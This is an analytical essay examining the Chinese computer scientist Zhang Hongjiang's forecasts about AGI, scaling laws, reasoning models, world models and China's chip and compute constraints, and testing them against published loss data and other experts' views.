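# Zhang Hongjiang on large models, scaling and the arrival of AGI

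## Who is Zhang Hongjiang, and how near does he think AGI is?

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, executive and investor who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, in 2018. He holds a doctorate from the Technical University of Denmark and became known for his work in multimedia computing, which studies how computers can analyse and search images and video. He joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley in 1995. In 1999 he returned to China and helped to set up Microsoft's business there, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). From 2011 to 2016 he ran Kingsoft, a Chinese software company, and he founded its cloud-computing arm. In 2017 he joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm.

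Accounts of his role at BAAI differ. Tsinghua AIR's *ZHANG Hongjiang joined AIR as Distinguished Visiting Professor* (2021) names him as BAAI's chairman. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, calls him "Chairman" in its heading but chairman of the Academic Advisory Committee in its text. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), a report from BAAI's annual conference, gives the chairman as Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University. "Founder and former chairman" is therefore the safe description of Zhang. He is also an investor. Bit Wise lists ByteDance, which builds its own large models, among Source Code Capital's notable investments. Moonshot AI, a model company whose chief executive Zhang has publicly praised, is not on that list, but the list is only a selection, so it doesn't show whether the firm has a stake. Investors in AI companies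 gain when other people expect fast progress, so his forecasts need checking against what happened.

Most of those forecasts concern large models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on vast data and usable for many tasks. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After enough rounds, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason as by-products of learning to predict text.

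Most large models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer computes how the tokens in a passage relate to one another, whereas earlier systems gave each word one fixed set of coordinates regardless of context. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang gives the example of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where related clues may be dozens of chapters apart. A multimodal model is one network that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Researchers disagree about that definition, which is partly why their forecasts differ.

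### After ChatGPT

In December 2025, Zhang said that people had seen AGI as a problem for future generations until ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. He said ChatGPT's unexpected abilities, and even its "hallucinations" (false statements made in a confident tone), made AGI tangible. He was speaking at T-EDGE, the annual conference of the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, as reported in *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The remark describes a change in what people in the field thought possible and does not imply a date for AGI.

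At BAAI's conference in June 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video and predicted, according to Global Times, that within ten years AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain". Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) mentions a question-and-answer session without naming the questioner. Altman's prediction is not evidence of when Zhang expects AGI. Zhang's own forecast that year, made in December, was about business. He predicted that generative AI would rewrite the software industry and that large-scale commercial use might follow within one and a half to two years.

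### What Sora had learned

The fullest record of his thinking comes from a panel in Beijing in March 2024. The host was The Intellectual (知识分子), a non-profit that runs discussions on science and its governance, and its editor-in-chief, the evolutionary biologist Zhou Zhonghe, moderated. The other speakers were Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. The English text is a machine-assisted translation that Bit Wise, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, checked only for obvious errors. It is good enough to follow the arguments, but too rough to support conclusions that depend on exact wording.

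The discussion began with Sora, OpenAI's system for generating video from a written description. OpenAI had released clips the month before but not the model, so Zhang was judging it from about 40 demonstration videos. Their resolution and length impressed him. They ran up to 60 seconds, while the rival company Runway had managed only a few. The clip that shocked him most showed off-road jeeps on a rough mountain road, keeping to their side and taking the bends naturally.

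Zhang contrasted Sora with conventional computer graphics, in which a programmer builds three-dimensional models of the car and the landscape, then writes rules for how the car moves through the landscape. Nobody built such models or wrote such rules for Sora. It wasn't programmed to keep cars on the right, as in most countries, or to make a car hit the hill if it fails to turn. If its videos follow these rules anyway, Zhang argued, it must have learned them from its training videos. He concluded that Sora could understand the physical world as well as language.

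Zhou was not convinced and said it still looked like imitation to him. Zhang accepted the word, but cited the physicist Richard Feynman's saying that he could not understand what he could not create. Zhang then asked whether our new ability to produce such scenes doesn't mean we understand them.

Feynman's rule doesn't show that Sora understands what it generates. Under that rule, whoever cannot create a thing does not understand it. Zhang needs the converse, that whoever can create a thing understands it, which does not follow. A player piano, for example, produces a sonata without understanding music. It is also unclear whose understanding is at issue. OpenAI's engineers built Sora but wrote no rules about jeeps, so their success in building it can't show that Sora understands anything.

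Part of the argument still holds. A player piano can play only the roll someone has put in it, whereas Sora produced scenes to order. Zhang's contrast with hand-built graphics is a fair reason to think Sora had stored regularities and was not just replaying recordings. But those regularities may have been shallow. Driving on the right is a traffic convention, and nearly all footage of cars shows them following the road, so a system that had learned only what road videos usually look like would pass both of Zhang's tests. A harder test would change one condition, such as the jeep's weight or the wetness of the road, and check whether the motion changed as it should, but Zhang gave no example of this.

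Xue Lan agreed with him about imitation, arguing that people also learn by taking in examples and gradually forming patterns from them. Li Hang agreed that such models were beginning to pick up common sense and physical law, but he put more weight on the gaps. He said Sora processed pixels without accurately recognising which object was a car and which was a road. It also lacked the three-dimensional knowledge that lets a person who sees a face imagine the back of the head. Huang Tiejun has since made a related criticism of diffusion models such as Sora, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to build a picture. In the interview that Geopolitechs published, he says the method excels at realistic images but does not focus on the relationships between the objects in them.

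Zhang's later remarks also count against the strong reading. In March 2024 he said that Sora excited him because a system that understands the physical world can direct robots. By December 2025, zhangxinyue reports, he was saying that general-purpose robots would stay out of reach without breakthroughs in world models, which predict how a physical or simulated environment will change. If the jeep clip had shown full understanding, much of the work on world models would already have been done. Zhang did, however, call Sora's grasp of the physical world "preliminary" at the panel.

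### Emotion, creativity and free will

Later in the discussion, Zhou asked how far off true AGI was. Li Hang answered that the term had no strict definition. He said AI usually ends up doing a task well if people can define it clearly and score the result. But he considered emotion, creativity and free will to be features of living beings, not tasks, and thought that giving a machine emotions would amount to creating a living person. He did not expect AI to match people's capacity to daydream and imagine within ten or twenty years.

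Zhang accepted two of the three points but disputed the one about emotion. He suggested that emotion works as a reward function for humans. In machine learning, a reward function scores outcomes, and the system learns to act in ways that raise its score. On this view, fear and pleasure are scores too, and a model with enough data about how people respond could learn the function that produces them. Zhang admitted that this function would be enormously complicated, but he thought the complexity supported his case, because large models already help with complex molecular materials, where the equations are close to impossible to solve directly.

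Zhang and Li were partly addressing different questions. Zhang claimed that AI might *simulate* emotions, which Li could accept while denying that the machine felt anything. Zhang's argument would lead to a model that predicts what a grieving person will do, but he didn't address whether anything in the model grieves.

The concession on creativity and free will matters more for his idea of AGI, because if AI cannot match people in those respects and AGI is still coming, then AGI as he understands it does not require them. At the panel he said that AGI stands for generality, and that AI used to be about single abilities and was now about intelligence in general. Zhou raised an objection from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that data-driven systems cannot reach AGI. Zhang replied that LeCun was using his own definition and that "by my definition, we're moving in that direction",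 but he never spelled that definition out. Asked about the view that large models are one piece of a puzzle with many pieces missing, he said that a philosopher must have come up with it.

In December 2025 he still made an exception for creativity, advising students to cultivate it, along with curiosity, and saying that AI cannot replicate either. In the same talk he said that AI's IQ was already passing that of humans, and that superintelligence, unlike earlier technologies, would eliminate work itself and not just particular jobs. These statements are hard to reconcile, because many jobs call for some creativity, and if AI cannot supply it, some work should remain. He was more measured at the 2024 panel, where he expected AI to replace workers of average skill and most assistants but thought the best in each field had little to fear.

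### The "final form" of AGI

By December 2024 Zhang was calling multimodal large models "the ultimate models for AGI", according to TMTPost's *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024). He reasoned that people use language with each other but also deal with the world through sight and hearing, so a system that is to understand everything must combine all three in one model. He predicted that such models would then enable robots to learn and reason on their own, and that each person would eventually have a "personal autopilot".

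BAAI has since produced evidence for part of this. Its model Emu3, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, converts text, images and video into tokens and predicts the next token. Geopolitechs reports that it performs about as well as leading specialised models at interpreting and generating images. When the researchers added robot actions as tokens, it also matched purpose-built systems on a test of robotic manipulation. Emu3 shows that one method can handle many kinds of data. It does not show that AGI must take this form, let alone that nothing better will follow, though the word "ultimate" implies both.

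### Forecasts with dates, and phrases without

TMTPost also reports that Zhang expects unified multimodal models to bring the "AGI singularity" closer. A singularity usually means a point after which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee the results. As a forecast this is empty, because he gave no year and any progress would bring the event "closer". His claim about AI's IQ is empty too, because he named no test. Zhang gave no year for AGI when Zhou asked the panel directly, and the reports of his December 2024 and December 2025 talks don't include one either. But he has given dates for three nearer developments.

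In December 2023 Zhang forecast that generative AI would be in large-scale commercial use by the middle to end of 2025. A year later TMTPost, which runs the conference where he made the forecast, said that events had supported it, citing American business software. The same article conceded that there had been few "killer" applications so far and that software services in China would take longer to change. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by December 2025, according to zhangxinyue's report. That is large-scale use, though much of it is not commercial in the sense of companies rebuilding their software. According to BAAI's own list of trends for 2026, as summarised by Huanqiu, companies had become disillusioned after their early trials, and products of measurable commercial value were only then emerging. Zhang was therefore right about adoption, but the software industry has been slower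 to change than he predicted.

His second forecast is harder to judge. In December 2025 he told young entrepreneurs that 2026 might bring a turning point in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and that this would unlock real agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. He did not say what agents would have to do for the year to count as a turning point. Huanqiu reports that BAAI's annual conference in June 2026 held three forums on agents, up from one the year before. This is a sign of growing interest in agents, but it doesn't show what they can do.

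Zhang's third forecast was general-purpose robots in five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He expected industrial robots that do one category of task much sooner. Nothing so far suggests that he was too cautious. In a June 2026 newspaper interview, Yu Qian, the chairman of a self-driving company, said that AI had almost entered the AGI era in the digital world but still drove far worse than people do (Li, 2026, *轻舟智航董事长于骞：用更强“大脑”竞逐物理AI*). On the same newspaper page, Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, says that robots are still weak at generalising and at handling many tasks. He expects that they will need a long period of development before they are widely used in homes, because of safety, battery life and the complexity of the surroundings.

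### Huang Tiejun and Zhang Yaqin

Two of Zhang's colleagues have been more willing to name a year. Huang Tiejun long estimated that AGI would arrive around 2045, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which cites a 2015 article and a 2024 statement that AI would be able to do anything humans can do within 20 years. By 2026 he was saying that AGI already existed "to a certain extent", depending on the definition. He says we have AGI if it only has to perform a wide variety of tasks as people do, but if it has to be self-aware, it has not arrived or the question is open. He also has a timetable in levels, reported by Huanqiu, in which AI that surpasses humans in cognition is arriving now and AI that surpasses them in bodily skill should follow around 2035.

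Zhang Yaqin, who is easy to confuse with Zhang Hongjiang in English, is the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* (Zhang, 2024), he gives a separate estimate that AGI will arrive 15 to 20 years from June 2024, or roughly 2039 to 2044. He divides the path into three stages, each ending when AI passes what he calls a new Turing test. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. He allows up to five years for language, images, sound and video, up to ten for robots and other machines in the physical world, and up to twenty for "biological intelligence", which connects large models with brains and living bodies.

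That last stage accounts for much of the gap between his date and claims that AGI is close. Few definitions of AGI require a link to the human body, and without that stage his timetable would end in about 2034. The three men nearly agree on robots, where the question is concrete enough to compare their forecasts. Zhang Yaqin's ten years end in 2034, Huang's level would be reached in about 2035, and Zhang Hongjiang's range ends in 2035.

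## Why does he expect scaling to keep working?

Zhang expects AGI to come out of large models because he believes in the scaling law, an empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and compute grow. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Zhang has sometimes drawn conclusions from the scaling law that it doesn't support.

### What the formula predicts

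For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss, a penalty for poor predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss for the whole test text is the average over all its tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

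The 2020 paper found that loss follows a power law. If a developer spends compute C as efficiently as possible, then roughly

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is why developers took them seriously. They could train small models and estimate how well a far more expensive one would predict.

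The exponent is small, though, so doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.97, a fall of around 3%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that each doubling of model size or data cuts the loss by only a few percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Zhang once spoke of scaling current models up 1,000 times. If he meant compute, the loss would fall by about 29%, since 1,000^−0.05 is about 0.71.

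He may have meant the number of adjustable values in the model, in which case the increase would take much more compute. Under the 2020 recipe, model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73, so a model 1,000 times larger needs about 13,000 times the compute. In 2022 DeepMind researchers concluded that data should grow in proportion to model size, which would raise the compute needed to a million times.

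A 29% fall in loss does not make a model 29% more able, because loss is an average over every token, and many tokens test only grammar or stock phrases. A model can lower that average by learning trivia or by getting better at the few tokens that require reasoning. Success on long tasks can also rise much faster than accuracy on each step. If a task takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 12% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it about 36% of the time.

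Training after pre-training can also make a model more capable without changing the base model's loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were nearly equal, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica credits much of that difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to do more of whatever earned a good score.

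The scaling law forecasts how well a model will predict. To conclude that scaling will lead to AGI, Zhang must also assume that lower loss will keep bringing new abilities until models have every one that matters.

### Seven trillion dollars

At the Beijing panel in March 2024, Zhang said that the industry now saw the transformer as a direct path to AGI and that its limit was still far away. The next step, he said, was to make it bigger and train it on more data. He attributed the rush for chips, data-centre space and electricity to a shared belief in the scaling law. He acknowledged only one problem, a possible shortage of data, which he thought developers should find ways to overcome.

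Zhang said that people who expected scaling to hit a limit soon were "not real practitioners", in Bit Wise's translation, and that anyone doing the work would believe in the scaling law. People who train models do see results before outsiders. But people who believe in scaling are also more likely to take jobs scaling models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. His description also doesn't fit his opponents very well. Yann LeCun worked at Meta, which trained large models, and Li Hang of ByteDance agreed with Zhang only partially.

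An audience member then asked about Sam Altman's plan to raise $7 trillion for the chip industry, which had been in the news since February (e.g. Daniel (2024), *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). Zhang defended the number as a reasonable prediction from the scaling law and said the real need might be even greater. In the same answer, he brought up models scaled up 1,000 times, which would need more computing power for both training and inference (running a trained model to get an answer), as well as more buildings and electricity.

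Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, was less enthusiastic that month. In CGTN's *OpenAI's $7t AI chip plan has more of a 'marketing value'* (2024), he says the key issue is how the money will be used, and asks whether it would change anything fundamental.

The scaling law predicts a model's loss from the compute used to train it, so it cannot produce a figure like $7 trillion by itself. A budget also requires a price for compute and a target loss, and nobody knew what loss AGI would require. Zhang supplied neither number. He showed that someone who already wants a model 1,000 times larger will need an enormous amount of money, but not whether the model would be worth it.

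### LeCun, Zhu Songchun and the electric car

LeCun objects that the loss in text pre-training measures only how well a model predicts words, and text holds only part of what people know. A child learns how a cup tips and spills long before she can read, and could not put most of that knowledge into words. Such a model never has to find out what an action would do. More compute lowers its prediction error but may not close this gap. Li Hang, who had discussed the matter with LeCun in Hong Kong, summed up the problem as a lack of world models.

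Zhang replied that LeCun was using his own definition of AGI. That doesn't answer the objection, because whether a model can foresee the results of an action is a question of fact that no definition can settle. Li Hang gave a better reply, arguing that models that learn from images and video as well as text should come closer to a world model. Zhang has since moved towards LeCun. zhangxinyue reports that in December 2025 Zhang named LeCun and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as leaders of world-model research that offered "promising directions".

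Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has a different complaint. He wants AI research to aim at "small data, big task" and thinks the field has been doing the reverse. In a 2017 essay he contrasted a parrot, which repeats speech after hearing it many times but has no idea what it is for, with a crow that learns to drop nuts where cars will crack them and to fetch the pieces when the traffic lights have stopped the cars. The crow has its own goal, understands cause and effect, and needs few examples.

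The scaling law gives this argument some support. If every 3% improvement requires doubling the compute, the learner is very wasteful compared with a crow, and adding resources hides the waste without removing its cause. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer training tokens to reach a given loss. Scale therefore makes models somewhat less wasteful with data, though this finding doesn't show whether they acquire goals or a grasp of causes.

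Xue Lan worried that the field might be missing something better, and asked how anyone would know that a design was the best once everyone had invested in it. Zhang replied that alternating current became mainstream, and that direct current was eventually used only for batteries. This is a poor example for him, because direct current also runs most electronics and carries power over some of the world's longest transmission lines. Xue's own example was the electric car, which competed with petrol cars early in the last century, lost, and came back many years later.

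Li Hang again gave the best evidence for Zhang's side. He said researchers had tried to replace the transformer, and some alternatives looked good at small scale, but none had beaten it once scaled up. That is a fair reason to keep using transformers, but it doesn't rule out Xue's worry, because no alternative has received nearly as much money and engineering work.

### Was o1's gain exponential?

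By December 2024 people were saying that scaling had slowed. Zhang denied that it had slowed significantly. Even if pre-training was slowing, he said, OpenAI's o1 had opened "a new dimension". As a reasoning model, o1 could make use of extra compute at inference. According to TMTPost, he said that inference scaling had reached an inflection point and was "showing exponential growth".

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports the original results. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, in a second chart, against the compute used for thinking. Accuracy climbs steadily in both charts, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor.

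Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis means the compute required grows exponentially with accuracy. In OpenAI's chart for thinking time, about 100 times the compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or about nine percentage points for each doubling. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep.

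Zhang was therefore wrong about the shape of the curve, at least going by o1's published results, but right that there was a second dimension. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception is a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that developers changed several things in the same few months, so longer thinking can't explain all of the acceleration.

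More thinking also helps some tasks much more than others. OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised its score on the AIME from 74% to 83%, but on a set of doctoral-level science questions only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

In September 2025 Zhang added learning from experience to his reasons for optimism. A system that learns by acting and seeing what happens depends less on a fixed stock of human writing, which would ease the data shortage he had mentioned in 2024. Such learning is also a step towards Zhu's crow. Zhang also said that thinking time was doubling every six months, which would mean a hundredfold increase in a little over three years. On o1's curve, doubling the thinking time would fall far short of doubling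 ability, since each doubling would add about nine points in the middle of the range and less near the top.

His figure resembles a better-known one from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR timed people on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, this had doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for o3. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports faster recent growth, equivalent to a doubling about every three and a half months.

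This growth is exponential, and it is the strongest evidence for the kind of progress Zhang describes. But it is measured by how long the work takes a person, not how long the model thinks. It is also growth over calendar time, during which developers kept adding compute and improving their methods, so ability can rise quickly from year to year even when each added unit of compute improves it less than the one before.

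### What he conceded in December 2025

A year after denying any significant slowdown, Zhang told the same conference that the scaling law was less efficient than three to five years earlier, "with a flatter growth curve". He also called the transformer the most effective design so far but not the only viable one. In March 2024 he had compared its rivals to direct current. He still believed that scaling was far from its limit and had only just begun for reasoning models.

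Zhang's first concession, as reported, could mean two things. He may have meant only that each further improvement takes a larger absolute amount of compute. That is true of any power law, which always flattens when plotted against compute on an ordinary scale, so the law would have been working exactly as Kaplan and colleagues described. Or he may have meant that each doubling of compute now produced a smaller percentage improvement than before, in which case the law itself was weakening.

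The question had come up because of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist. According to Zhang, Sutskever had said that the scaling law was nearly exhausted and that relying on it would be a mistake, then clarified that he wanted the industry to explore new technical paths without abandoning scaling. Zhang had just praised the search for new designs himself, so he had little to dispute in the clarified view. He did not address whether scaling could reach AGI without those new paths.

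His positive evidence was thin. He cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that marginal improvements in performance exceed marginal investments. Performance and money have no common unit, so this presumably means that better models earn back their cost. That is a reason to invest, but it isn't much evidence about AGI. He also cited a report in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that more chips would significantly improve its model, but this was an expectation rather than a measured result.

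Other sources better support his claim that reasoning had room to grow. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news outlet Transformer, explains that reasoning offered gains comparable to those of larger pre-training runs for a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who saw plenty of easy gains left in reasoning and thought that pre-training "isn't dead". Such gains get harder to find as spending rises. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* points out that reasoning training could grow very fast only while it was a small part of total training compute. Once it catches up, its growth should slow to the overall rate, about fourfold a year.

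### Pre-training in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Zhang said something close to this in March 2024, and Pachocki, as OpenAI's chief scientist, had the loss measurements.

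overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the move from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47%. That sounds modest, and it is a good illustration of how little a loss figure tells anyone about ability. The mathematics also counts against the view, which Zhang attributed to LeCun, that data-driven systems cannot really reason. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that training on text alone is insufficient, because such models also go through reinforcement learning.

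Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Zhang's December 2025 position looks good given this evidence. Pre-training had been on a flatter curve but was far from its limit, since the steep fall began two months after he spoke. His December 2024 denial looks worse. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning. So OpenAI's pre-training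 had slowed a great deal, and the company was relying mostly on the second dimension that Zhang had offered as a fallback.

The figures do not show that more compute caused the recent improvement. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, but testing the scaling law requires plotting it against training compute, a chart Raschka would like to see. Under the 2020 formula, compute that grows at a steady rate lowers the loss by a steady percentage each year, so a sudden sevenfold acceleration needs another explanation, such as better methods or a burst of spending.

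In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. If that is right, the recent pace is partly catching up and may not last. The measurement is also in doubt, because the test data is a small sample of OpenAI's own code and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely.

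Jared Kaplan, who helped lead the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica reports that Anthropic warns a limit on pre-training would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. This fits Zhang's later position, that pre-training is one dimension among others, better than his case for $7 trillion, which considered only size.

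Better methods also reduce the compute that a given result requires. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that they cut it by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over six years of better methods would be equivalent to a thousandfold increase in compute. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes methods that help more in larger training runs. A method might double efficiency in a tiny run and multiply it a thousandfold in a very large one. The essay cites research from 2025 that attributes the vast majority of apparent algorithmic progress in pre-training to a handful of such methods. Developers would get little from them without scale, so some of the progress credited to algorithms also depends on increased compute.

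In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress comes from outside pre-training, using reasoning models whose trained weights are public. Among models with the same pre-training loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, both dimensions Zhang described in December 2024 matter, and neither alone accounts for most of the progress.

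None of this establishes how loss relates to AGI. As the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki now expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7. Zhang's forecasts don't include a comparable figure for AGI.

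## What does he say about the pace of AI in China?

Chinese companies did very well out of the mobile internet, mostly by building applications on technology others had invented. At the Beijing panel in March 2024, Li Hang expected AI to offer similar opportunities, many of which wouldn't need a model as large as GPT-4. Zhang disagreed, saying "this time may be really different", in Bit Wise's translation. He warned that China could not assume it would catch up through applications just because it had done so before.

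His reason was that a general model absorbs the applications around it. Whenever OpenAI released a new version or feature, he said, some companies went bankrupt because the model could now do what they sold. He compared this to software companies' fear of Microsoft's operating system in the 1990s, but thought antitrust law would not help this time because the model itself was so strong. If he was right, an update from a foreign developer could wipe out the applications industry of a country without leading general models of its own.

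### Seventy points against ninety

Zhang said that a company with a specialised model scoring 70 out of 100 will always be afraid that someone will build a general model that scores 90 and does the same job along with everything else. Li Hang replied that the small model might also score 90, and cost less. Zhang said that all kinds of translation software had died after ChatGPT came out. Li mentioned American companies that had found GPT-4 expensive to adapt to their field, or had failed with it. Zhang blamed GPT-4 itself, saying it hadn't reached 90 yet.

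No evidence could disprove that answer. If a general model beats the specialised ones, he is right, and if it doesn't, he can say it wasn't a 90-point model. He also didn't address cost, Li's main point. Suppose a company pays $50,000 to build a specialised model that costs 0.1 cents per use, while an equally good general model costs 1 cent. The specialised model saves 0.9 cents per use, so it pays for itself after about 5.6 million uses. A bank that screens card payments would reach that number quickly, but a law firm that reviews contracts never would.

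The translation example was also too strong. DeepL, a German company that sells machine translation, raised $300 million two months after the panel.

Zhang still holds the general view. In September 2026 he said that models could now achieve gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a general model without specialised training can therefore outperform most professionals on specialised problems, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). His example compares the general model with people, whereas Li was comparing it with a cheaper model.

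The market seems to be splitting on that comparison. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models, which anyone can download, for repetitive automation, and that this will draw investment into efficient models for particular fields. That is close to Li's position. But the post also says that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that open models make a task much cheaper only once they can do it. Zhang was right about where new abilities would come from, though many customers do then look for something cheaper, as Li said they would.

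Neither of them foresaw that the cheaper option might itself be a huge general model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### From talent to computing power

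Asked in 2024 where China stood, Zhang said that AI was a combination of talent, hardware and data. He said there were many ways to make up for a lack of data, then went straight to talent. He cited Stanford University's AI Index, in which Chinese institutions took the first nine places for the number of AI papers published and MIT came tenth. He concluded that China had plenty of talent and had to turn quantity into quality. When Zhou Zhonghe objected that China needed top researchers, not just large numbers, Zhang agreed and added that AI would probably replace the people who only added to the numbers.

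Zhang didn't discuss hardware, which is strange because the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and he defended Altman's $7 trillion chip plan at the same event. Li Hang addressed the chip shortage but called it a relatively short-term problem. When an audience member suggested that the state pool the country's best chips, Xue Lan said this might have worked under the old planned economy but would be very difficult now.

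According to zhangxinyue, by December 2025 Zhang was calling computing power the ultimate bottleneck, with energy and grid capacity as further limits. He said the United States had abundant energy but a limited grid and slow data-centre construction, and he expected American innovation and capital to deal with both problems.

The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes China as having the electricity but lacking the chips, while America has the chips and the money but lacks the electricity. Wang Jian of Alibaba Cloud told Global Times in March 2026 that power was not a pressing bottleneck at China's current scale of computing. The supply of chips clearly was a bottleneck. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target. The company's president blamed the supply of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and said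 Tencent had long wanted to buy them but couldn't, according to China Securities Journal (2026).

The gap in spending is also large. The four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend close to $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about three quarters of it on computing for AI. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) gives the Chinese figure in its title. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but even the AI share of the American figure is more than seven times the Chinese figure. Zhang's later emphasis fits these numbers much better than his earlier one.

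### Why cheaper models can need more chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones at a much lower cost, which seemed to offer a way around the shortage. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Zhang thinks that cheaper models instead raise the total demand for compute.

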